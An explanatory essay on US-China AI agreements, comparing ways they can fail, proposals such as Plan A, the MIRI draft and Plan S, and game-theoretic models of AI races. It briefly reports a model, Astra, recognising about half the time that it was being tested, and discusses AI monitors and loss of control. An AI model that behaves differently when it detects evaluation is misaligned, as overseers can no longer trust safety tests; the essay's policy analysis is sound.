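# How Bad Would the Failure of an International AI Agreement Be, and How Permissive Should Agreements Therefore Be?

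## What failure and permissiveness mean

An international AI agreement is an accord between states that limits the development of artificial intelligence (AI), whether or not it is legally a treaty. Most discussion concerns the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the most capable AI systems. The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but no agreement limits what either country may build.

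Suppose American and Chinese negotiators have a loose text that both presidents would sign this year. It lets AI development go on much as before and puts a few limits on the most powerful systems. Some officials would rather hold out for a strict text that halts the most dangerous work. Holding out may get them that text, but an election, a crisis over Taiwan or a technical leap by one side could end the talks before anyone signs. Signing the loose text is also risky, because it could collapse after three years or permit so much that it makes little difference. Before they choose, both governments need some estimate of what happens if they end up with neither agreement. The choice is difficult partly because people use "failure" for several different events and "loose" for several different properties of a text.

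### What makes AI more capable

AI capability depends mostly on compute and software progress. Compute means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI, and the processing power they supply. Developers train a model by running vast amounts of data through it and adjusting billions of its internal numbers to improve its outputs. With more compute, they can train a bigger model or train for longer, and then run more copies at once. Software progress means better algorithms, data and training methods, which raise capability without more chips.

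The effects of more compute and better methods multiply. If a developer doubles its compute and in the same year finds methods that need a third as much compute for a given result, it can do what would have taken six times its old compute with the old methods.

This matters for agreements because compute is much easier to limit than software progress. Advanced chips are physical goods that sit in large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so inspectors can hope to count them, but a researcher can carry a training method in their head. If an agreement froze compute for five years while methods improved threefold each year (an invented rate), a developer under the unchanged cap could end up doing what would have needed 3⁵, or 243, times as much compute on the day of signing. The freeze would probably slow the improvement in methods too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas,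 but it would be unlikely to stop it.

Limits can also produce an overhang, meaning compute or known techniques that pile up unused under an agreement and that a state could use at once if the agreement ended. A warehouse of idle chips is the simplest example.

So far, software progress has depended heavily on how many skilled researchers there are and how fast they work. If AI systems can do the research, a developer can run thousands of them around the clock, and the methods they find will make the next generation of AI researchers better still. The very fast progress that could result is called an intelligence explosion. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether each gain makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one, and on how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows the research. Some specialists think this loop has started. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University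 in Beijing, told a forum in Hong Kong that this kind of self-improvement is no longer theoretical, according to a Turkish report, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.

The feared end point is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general. The "SI Dialogue" between the two governments is therefore about AI of all kinds.)

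People fear superintelligence for two reasons. The first is loss of control. Developers might build systems that have goals nobody intended and are too capable for people to correct or switch off. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 that it is "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control with superintelligence" a thousand times more capable than people in every field. The second reason is that a rival state might get superintelligence first and keep control of it, and might then be able to disable its opponents' weapons or dictate terms to them.

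The risk of losing control of AI gives a government reason to go slowly, but a government that also fears a rival's dominance may hurry anyway, because slowing down alone gives up the lead without making the rival any more careful. The no-agreement race is the competition that would take place if the two states signed nothing, and much of what follows depends on how dangerous it is.

### Five kinds of failure

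An attempt to limit AI by agreement can fail in at least these ways:

- Talks never succeed, and the no-agreement race simply goes on.
- The states sign something too weak to matter.
- One party secretly breaks the limits while the other keeps to them.
- One party openly withdraws.
- The agreement reaches its end date and the parties do not renew it.

A signed agreement breaks down when its limits end before its purpose is met. This can happen through a secret breach, an open withdrawal or an expiry, which differ mainly in who knows about the breakdown and when they find out.

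A secret breach is one that only the cheating party knows about. That party might run a covert project, meaning a hidden and prohibited AI programme, or quietly prepare for a breakout, a rapid move past the agreed limits to gain a lead before others respond. The honest party's safety then depends on its response window, the time it has to detect a breakout and act before it loses its position. An intelligence explosion would shorten that window, because a lead of a few months could become a very large one.

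When a state withdraws openly, everyone at least knows that the limits are gone. But the state that leaves picks the moment and will probably have prepared for it. It may also leave for reasons that have little to do with the agreement. On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and the next day the Chinese government threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). If an AI agreement had been in force that week, China could have suspended it as a countermeasure.

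Both sides know years ahead when an agreement will expire. They can use the time to negotiate a renewal or to stockpile chips for use after it expires, and they may well do both. The US and China already have a trade agreement with an end date. Their tariff truce was due to lapse in the autumn of 2026, but Trump and Xi extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027 according to The Straits Times.

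An agreement too weak to matter is the hardest failure to notice, because nothing visibly breaks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 20 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved. According to VOA, the understanding appeared in no written statement after the meeting. Neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding covers the military use of AI, not its development, so it is not an agreement in the sense used here. But a limit on development could easily take the same form.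 Both leaders could announce it, the public could conclude that someone had dealt with the problem, and the race could continue with less political pressure to stop it.

### Catastrophic, or worse than the alternative?

"The collapse of an agreement would be catastrophic" can mean either that the world after the collapse would be terrible or that it would be worse than if the states had never signed. People confuse these two claims, but one can be true when the other is false.

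Suppose, using invented numbers, that a race without an agreement carries a 30% chance of disaster, through either loss of control or war. Two states sign an agreement, it collapses after three years, and the race that follows also carries a 30% chance of disaster. That risk is catastrophic by any ordinary standard, but the agreement did not cause it. The states are roughly where they would have been without the agreement, only three years later.

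Now suppose the risk after the collapse is 40%, because one side cheated its way to a lead or an overhang made the renewed race faster. Signing would then have raised the risk by ten percentage points. If researchers used the three years to learn how to make AI safer, the risk might instead be 25%, and even the failed agreement would have been worth having.

The danger after an agreement collapses is not enough to show that a government should refuse to sign, because the parties were already heading for disaster without one. But even if they would race anyway, they have nothing to lose by signing only if a breakdown would leave them no worse off than if they had never signed. Nobody can assume that in advance, especially if the breach is secret.

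The same arithmetic applies to talks that fail. They do no harm compared with the race that would have happened without them. But if a government turns down a loose agreement that would have cut the risk from 30% to 20%, holds out for a better one and gets nothing, it has given up a reduction of ten percentage points. That loss is easy to overlook because no treaty collapses.

### Permissive about what?

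Agreements range from strict to permissive according to how much AI development they allow. They can limit what AI systems are able to do, how much compute developers may use, or which research developers may carry out. Negotiators can decide separately how closely the parties monitor one another and how easily they can leave.

| What the terms govern | A loose version | A tight version |
|---|---|---|
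| Capability | Developers may build any system that passes safety tests | Nobody may build systems above a set level of ability |
| Compute | A high cap that affects only the largest training runs | A low cap on training, with existing chips under supervision |
| Research | All research may continue | A ban on some work, such as using AI to automate AI research |
| Monitoring | Each state reports on itself | Foreign inspectors work inside data centres |
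| Exit | A party may leave at once, at no cost | A party must give long notice and loses something by leaving |

An agreement can be permissive in one row and strict in another. Two states could allow each other generous amounts of compute and still insist on inspectors in every large data centre. They could also sign a near-total ban with no inspection, whose terms would be strict but would constrain only a state that chose to comply. "Permissive" and "strict" are therefore best kept for the limits on capability, compute and research, with monitoring and exit described separately.

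Positions that sound like opposition to all limits are often permissive on only some rows. DonanımHaber reported that Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese national advisory committee on AI, argued at the Hong Kong forum against restraining AI development in general, but would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. This would limit capability but leave compute and most research free. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and mandatory incident reports. His scheme would add some monitoring while leaving the pace of progress to scientific evidence and the market.

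The way drafters define a limit can also make it looser than it looks. When the administration issued its November measures, US rules already restricted direct sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms could still rent time on such chips in third countries. An agreement that capped the chips on each party's soil would likewise leave parties free to rent chips elsewhere.

Complete proposals include Plan A (the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal to delay superintelligence to 2040) and a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The danger that such an agreement breaks down can be a reason for either permissive or strict terms. Permissive terms may last longer because each party gives up less by staying in, while strict terms may fail sooner but leave the parties with less to race with if they do.

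### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China held talks on AI in May 2024 and then stopped for two years (aisafetychina newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed the agreement a few days later (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The American aim at that point was narrow. Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026).

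Xi then made a state visit to Washington in late September. The two governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold another round of their new dialogue by November. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and its fact sheet did not define an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The leaders reached no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

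Trump spoke bluntly against anything larger, telling reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and said that a country in front has no reason to open up. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, added that dialogue must not drift towards "global governance", Stan reports. The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, although it also said it would keep talking to the Americans (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). The two governments therefore disagree about whether to have limits and who should oversee them.

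Further meetings in November added little of substance. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the governments had still only agreed in principle to explore the incident channel, according to The Straits Times. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to a Taiwanese report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. No public result seems to have emerged by early December, and it is unclear whether the round took place. A related memorandum, meant to prevent accidents between the two countries' armed forces, has progressed slowly because US officials disagree about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*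 (2026). Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December.

There is some pressure for more caution. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading American AI companies, each published a call for it on 30 November. The speakers in Hong Kong were replying to them when they argued against a slowdown. VOA reported that US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

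Compared with the rows of the table, though, the two governments have agreed to almost nothing so far. They have accepted no limits on capability, compute or research, and there are no inspections. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be near the most that relations between the two countries allow. He believes China is close enough behind to think it can catch up, VOA reported. Even the incident channel needs preparation that neither government has announced. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which are serious enough to pass on.

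## What the main proposals would allow and forbid

Governments have not agreed on any limits, so the detailed terms come from private groups. The most detailed texts are Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development, and a much stricter draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025. MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone.

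The main options, ranked roughly from most to least permissive, are Plan A, two variants of it that allow less compute, the MIRI draft, a shutdown of AI development that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, and a shutdown that also dismantles the chip industry. For each one, a government would want to know what developers may and may not build, who checks compliance, and how the arrangement ends.

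### Plan A

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast, written as a year-by-year story up to 2040 with more than a dozen supplements on how the parts would work. In the story, the American government makes only good choices, while other governments act as they plausibly would, including cheating when that benefits them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post whose author wrote some of the plan. According to the AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, wants to replace the race with roughly a decade of slower and more open development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. He and his colleagues also want to spread power over AI across more companies and countries, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

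Everything else in the plan depends on joint control of chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would order these firms to ship only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check that they complied. They would then look for the chips that already exist. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through sales records. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the search could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country owned ten million advanced chips (an invented figure), the search would miss 150,000, about as many as a very large data centre holds.

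The chips that investigators found, and all new chips, would go into licensed data centres that the other side could audit. Some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet, and engineers would need a year or two to get it ready.

In the story, the two governments halt new training runs for about six months in 2029. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and by the same amount. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them, and people in every country can use them. By about 2035 the ceiling reaches the level of the best human experts at almost everything, and it stays there until about 2040.

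During that pause, developers run huge numbers of these expert-level systems and set many of them to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Because nobody can yet be sure that they are themselves aligned, the systems work inside sealed data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

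The plan lets compute grow quickly throughout. It caps the production of computing hardware and robots, but allows production to grow fourfold a year, which multiplies it by 64 in three years. The American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and compute equal to 5 billion H100s, or 50,000 data centres with 100,000 H100s each. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that specialists use as a unit of AI compute. Factories that depend on AI may operate only in special zones, which all parties monitor, because an uncontrolled industrial boom could start its own arms race.

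Regulators try to slow software progress, so that most of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs rather than better methods. Companies must publish nearly all of their algorithms, code and documentation immediately, so a company gains little by racing to find a method that its rivals will have the same day. There is no general ban on new methods, but if either government thinks one is too dangerous, the two can agree to ban it.

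The main exception to publication is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who stole them could run the model without restrictions, so they stay in guarded data centres. Information can pass from a research data centre to the public at no more than about one megabyte per second. At that speed, a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of weights would take about 32 years to get out.

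Separate data centres run finished models for customers and cannot train new ones. Customers may use slightly older models in complete privacy, but operators must keep logs when anyone uses AI for dangerous work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics.

The AI Futures Project also looked at more secretive arrangements. Its staff guess, very roughly, that 67% of advances in algorithms would leak under full publication, 47% if auditors censored what left the data centres, and 14% if the AI researchers lived on site and could not communicate with anyone outside. The project still prefers publication, because its staff worry more about governments regulating badly than about covert projects picking up published methods.

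American and Chinese auditors do most of the compliance checking, though outsiders can also search the published records. Other countries follow the rules but have little say in them. In return they get a share of the wealth, data centres on their territory and access to the AI systems.

If all goes well, the agreement ends in a handover around 2040. Once researchers are very confident that they have aligned AI systems, governments give those systems the final say over a few critical matters, such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected leaders and their Chinese counterparts continue to run ordinary policy. An intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards in the story, but Astral Codex Ten adds that if the aligned systems asked for time until 2100 to make superintelligence safe, people should agree. If the agreement breaks down before the handover, mutual compute destruction is meant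 to leave neither side with the data centres it built.

### Two variants with less compute

Some people who like Plan A's inspections dislike its enormous build-up of data centres. Two variants would keep chips scarce.

In the first version, the two governments heavily restrict the supply of chips but do not try to stop work on algorithms. One contributor to Plan A, who calls this version "Plan A*", expects software progress to continue but slow considerably for lack of compute, and guesses that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. Researchers could work on what they liked, but they could not test their ideas on ever larger clusters of chips.

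The second variant caps compute, and regulators would also try to keep software progress slow. Developers could go on improving AI, but almost entirely through better methods. If those methods became 50% more efficient each year (an invented rate), ten years of progress would be worth about a 58-fold increase in compute. Under Plan A, yearly chip production alone could grow by more than that in three years.

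Both variants need most of Plan A's verification measures. Inspectors would still have to find existing chips, watch the factories and audit the data centres, because a cap on compute would have little effect if either side could hide a large stock of chips. The first variant relies on the shortage of chips to limit how fast software improves, while the second also needs someone to set that limit and notice when it is exceeded.

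### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty by members of MIRI's technical governance team, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. They call many of the draft's numbers best guesses that need further study.

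The main limits apply to training. They are in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, the individual calculations that a computer performs while it trains a model:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run in advance and hand over their code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and developers may use only methods from an approved list.
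- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.
- Developers may not put more than 10²³ FLOP of further training into a model that existed before the agreement.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the maximum. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter version for general readers, about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the maximum, by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4. The draft would let companies keep running all of these models for customers. It limits further training separately because the weights of many older models are already public and nobody can recall them.

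Developers could evade a limit on training by training in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues chose this size to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic 50% of their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so they need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in under three hours.

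Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters, though the drafters expect the smallest ones to take longer. Under their timetable, authorities would begin monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, then spend up to two years on the rest. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of small clusters would have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

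Factories could keep making AI chips only if inspectors could track each one from production to installation. The governing council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, to prevent a stockpile that would help a state race ahead after leaving the agreement.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, power readings and repeat runs of declared work. A fairly simple method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model must exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips run existing models. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

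The draft is much stricter than Plan A on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what once took 432. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, until home computers became a danger. The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across many sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. A research office would decide which of this work may continue under supervision and which must stop. People could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain legal.

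To enforce this, inspectors could interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors inside the riskiest organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because relatively few people are involved. They estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and say that many in the field believe only a few hundred are critical.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council that acts only when all its members agree. More countries could join the council later. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

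A party that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The council would have to approve each inspection, so either the United States or China could block one on its own soil. The two governments would also keep spying on each other, and the technical body would pass both of them everything it learned. Whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad for themselves and their families.

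MIRI wants nearly every country to join, but the draft has terms for those that refuse. Members would normally deny these countries AI chips and chipmaking machines. In a separate post on non-signatories, MIRI also proposes banning imports of their AI services, and argues that researchers who move abroad to do prohibited work should risk arrest. Countries that join would get access to the members' data centres for approved uses, and poorer ones would get technical help.

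If a country or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, whether or not its government had signed, members could take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and, at the extreme, bombing data centres. Members should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. A single member could act without the council's permission, but it would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and the council would review the attack. Other members promise not to retaliate against a measured attack.

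The agreement has no end date. Governments might lift it once researchers had reliably solved alignment problems for years, experts agreed that the methods would work on superintelligence, and an internationally monitored project was ready to build superintelligence carefully. A state could leave on 12 months' notice but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign all of this soon, and sketch one possible route to it in six stages. In the first, the two leaders issue a joint declaration, promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure. Each country also starts tracking its own chips. In the second stage, they set up secure lines between senior officials, report to each other once a year on their most consequential AI systems and give notice of large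 training runs. The incident channel that Trump and Xi have agreed in principle to explore would be a small part of this stage.

The two governments negotiate binding limits only in the third stage, when they also test ways to verify them. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth. In the fifth, researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. In the last stage, they build superintelligence using the solutions they have found.

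### Plan S and the end of the chip industry

Plan S is the AI Futures Project's own alternative to Plan A. It would ban AI research and development that needs a lot of compute in every major country for as long as governments chose. Companies could keep offering their existing models. The project's researchers imagine that the banned work would become as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and that AI would improve at no more than a tenth of its former speed.

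This would be easier to inspect than Plan A in one respect, because with no new large-scale research to examine, auditors would not need to see any company's algorithms. They would still need to know where the chips are and confirm that nobody is training new models.

The AI Futures Project thinks that in the best versions of Plan S, governments first stop making the most advanced systems more capable. They then take several years to work out a safe and broadly beneficial way forward, and resume development when they have one. This version looks a lot like Plan A with a much longer halt at the beginning. Supporters of a stricter version would rather wait more than 25 years.

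Plan S and the MIRI draft have a lot in common, and both would leave the world with many working AI chips. Some readers of Plan A want to go further and have China, the United States and its allies destroy a large share of existing AI chips, along with the factories that make them and the lithography machines that print their circuits. Governments would also close the plants that build those machines and break up the expert teams, so that knowledge of how to build the machines faded. A slower version would stop producing lithography machines, shut down the existing ones over several years and let the stock of chips wear out.

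Scher and colleagues considered something similar. They estimate that without chips or a supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. They rejected that option because they think inspectors can track chips well enough, and because chips are useful for running AI models that are already safe. They therefore describe their own draft as the more permissive choice.

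The table compares the six options by what they limit, how closely the parties watch each other and how the agreement ends.

| Proposal | Capability | Compute | Research | Monitoring | Exit or planned end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Rises to top-human level by about 2035, then holds until about 2040 | Grows fast in licensed data centres | Public, with bans on methods both states judge dangerous | Auditors from both states, plus public records | Handover to aligned AI around 2040; mutual compute destruction if it breaks down |
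| Scarce chips, free research | Rises as methods improve | Tight limits on chip supply | No attempt to stop work on algorithms | Chip tracking and audits | Could follow Plan A |
| Capped compute, slow software | Rises slowly | Capped | Continues at a restricted pace | Chip tracking, audits and checks on software progress | Could follow Plan A |
| MIRI draft | Existing models stay; almost no progress in general-purpose AI | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s in declared sites | Bans on general-purpose AI methods and better chips; applications free | Inspectors on site, challenge inspections, interviews with researchers | No end date; 12 months' notice and loss of large clusters |
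| Plan S | Existing models stay; progress at least ten times slower | No large-scale training | Ban on compute-heavy AI research | Chip declarations and physical inspections | Development resumes when governments have a safe plan |
| Plan S without a chip industry | Falls as chips disappear | Most AI chips and chip factories destroyed or left to wear out | As in Plan S, with chip-making teams broken up | Mainly a watch for new factories | As in Plan S, but states must first rebuild the industry |

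## How dangerous a race with no agreement would be

Every option in the table would require governments to give up something they value, such as secrecy or an entire industry. How much they should give up depends on how dangerous a race with no agreement would be.

No two countries have ever raced to superintelligence, so nobody can work out the danger from past cases. Estimates have to rely on some theory about why competitors take risks, observations of how AI companies behave while they compete, and arguments about what states would do.

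### Why competitors cut corners

The standard model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a short technical report from Oxford University. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- Safety costs speed. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI.
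- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and nothing after a disaster.

The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much ground as the gap between the best possible team and the worst.

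Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. All n teams are then in the same position and choose the same s. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than losing, because the team expects s points if it wins and s(1 − e) if an equally careful rival does. The team therefore gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

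s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the level of enmity times the number of teams, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). When µ is 1 and two teams see each other's victory as ruin, the risk is 50%. It drops to zero if their enmity halves, and it is 80% with five teams at full enmity.

Real teams know more than this. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weak ones take the most risk, because they probably can't win otherwise. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the outcome depends on the gap between the top two teams, Δ. The runner-up can win only by setting its safety below the leader's level, s, by more than Δ. Winning that way would be worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win would be worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up therefore stops competing once the leader has cut its safety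 to s = Δ/e. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader settles at a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A lead twice as large would cut that to 20%.

The table applies the formulas to a few cases, all with µ at 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
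| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk here. But when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower it, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. Surprisingly, ignorance is safest. Openness is sometimes safer than secrecy and never worse in the cases the table covers, but outside the table it can be worse. For two bitter rivals with µ at 2, the risk is 33% under secrecy and 42% under openness.

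Luck plays no part in this contest, since the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager's *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) adds it, in a version with two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is 1, a state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time, so cutting corners gains it little. When m is 20, it wins 98% of the time. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into the earlier one.

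More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Decisiveness also largely determines whether openness helps. States that can see each other's progress may relax if they are far apart, or drop their precautions if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the relaxing effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. In the high-enmity example they plot, openness becomes the more dangerous condition once decisiveness (m) passes 6.

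They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments had a good idea of how long a bomb would take to build. The United States then spent enormous sums to build one faster, and went ahead with the first test although some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

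AI today is probably more like the atomic bomb in 1942 than in 1939. Developers know fairly well that more compute and better methods produce better models, and an intelligence explosion could make a small lead permanent. If so, an arrangement that only shows each side how close the other is could make things worse.

Secrecy has its own dangers, though. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had 4.

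Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The greater the risk from the loser's tests, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with its rival. This case is more realistic for AI, since every developer builds and uses risky systems during the race.

These percentages are not forecasts. The historical cases illustrate the models but do not test them, and nobody knows what m or µ would be for superintelligence. The models also assume that caution always slows a team down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of Anthropic, argues that caution can give a company an advantage. It describes a "race to the top", in which a company known for safety attracts better staff and its competitors copy it to keep up. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing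 the Frontier Essay* accepts that this happens, but points out that Anthropic also has to stay near the front to have much influence, which pushes everyone to go faster. It also says that even the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is far too low.

Companies already behave somewhat like the teams in the models. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, gives examples in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if a competitor did. Companies that once held back a finished model for many months were giving outside testers days or weeks. Brundage accepts that testing had become more efficient, but argues that if this were the whole explanation,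 companies would also have fixed more of the known problems before release.

After OpenAI later found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking, it paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). The testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

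### The case that a race would be catastrophic

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) argues against the United States racing to build superintelligence before China does. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and try to show that they make a race self-defeating.

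The first danger is war. If superintelligence would cancel China's nuclear deterrent, the Chinese government has a strong reason to stop an American project before it finishes. It might attack data centres or chip factories on a limited scale, by hacking or with conventional weapons, and hope that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to military force.

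They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of this. China might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be little reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which is hard when the project needs enormous data centres and thousands of people. Or China might think it could still win, in which case the race would be very close and neither side would have time to be careful. Chinese spies might keep the race close by stealing American models, but protecting those models better would make an attack more tempting.

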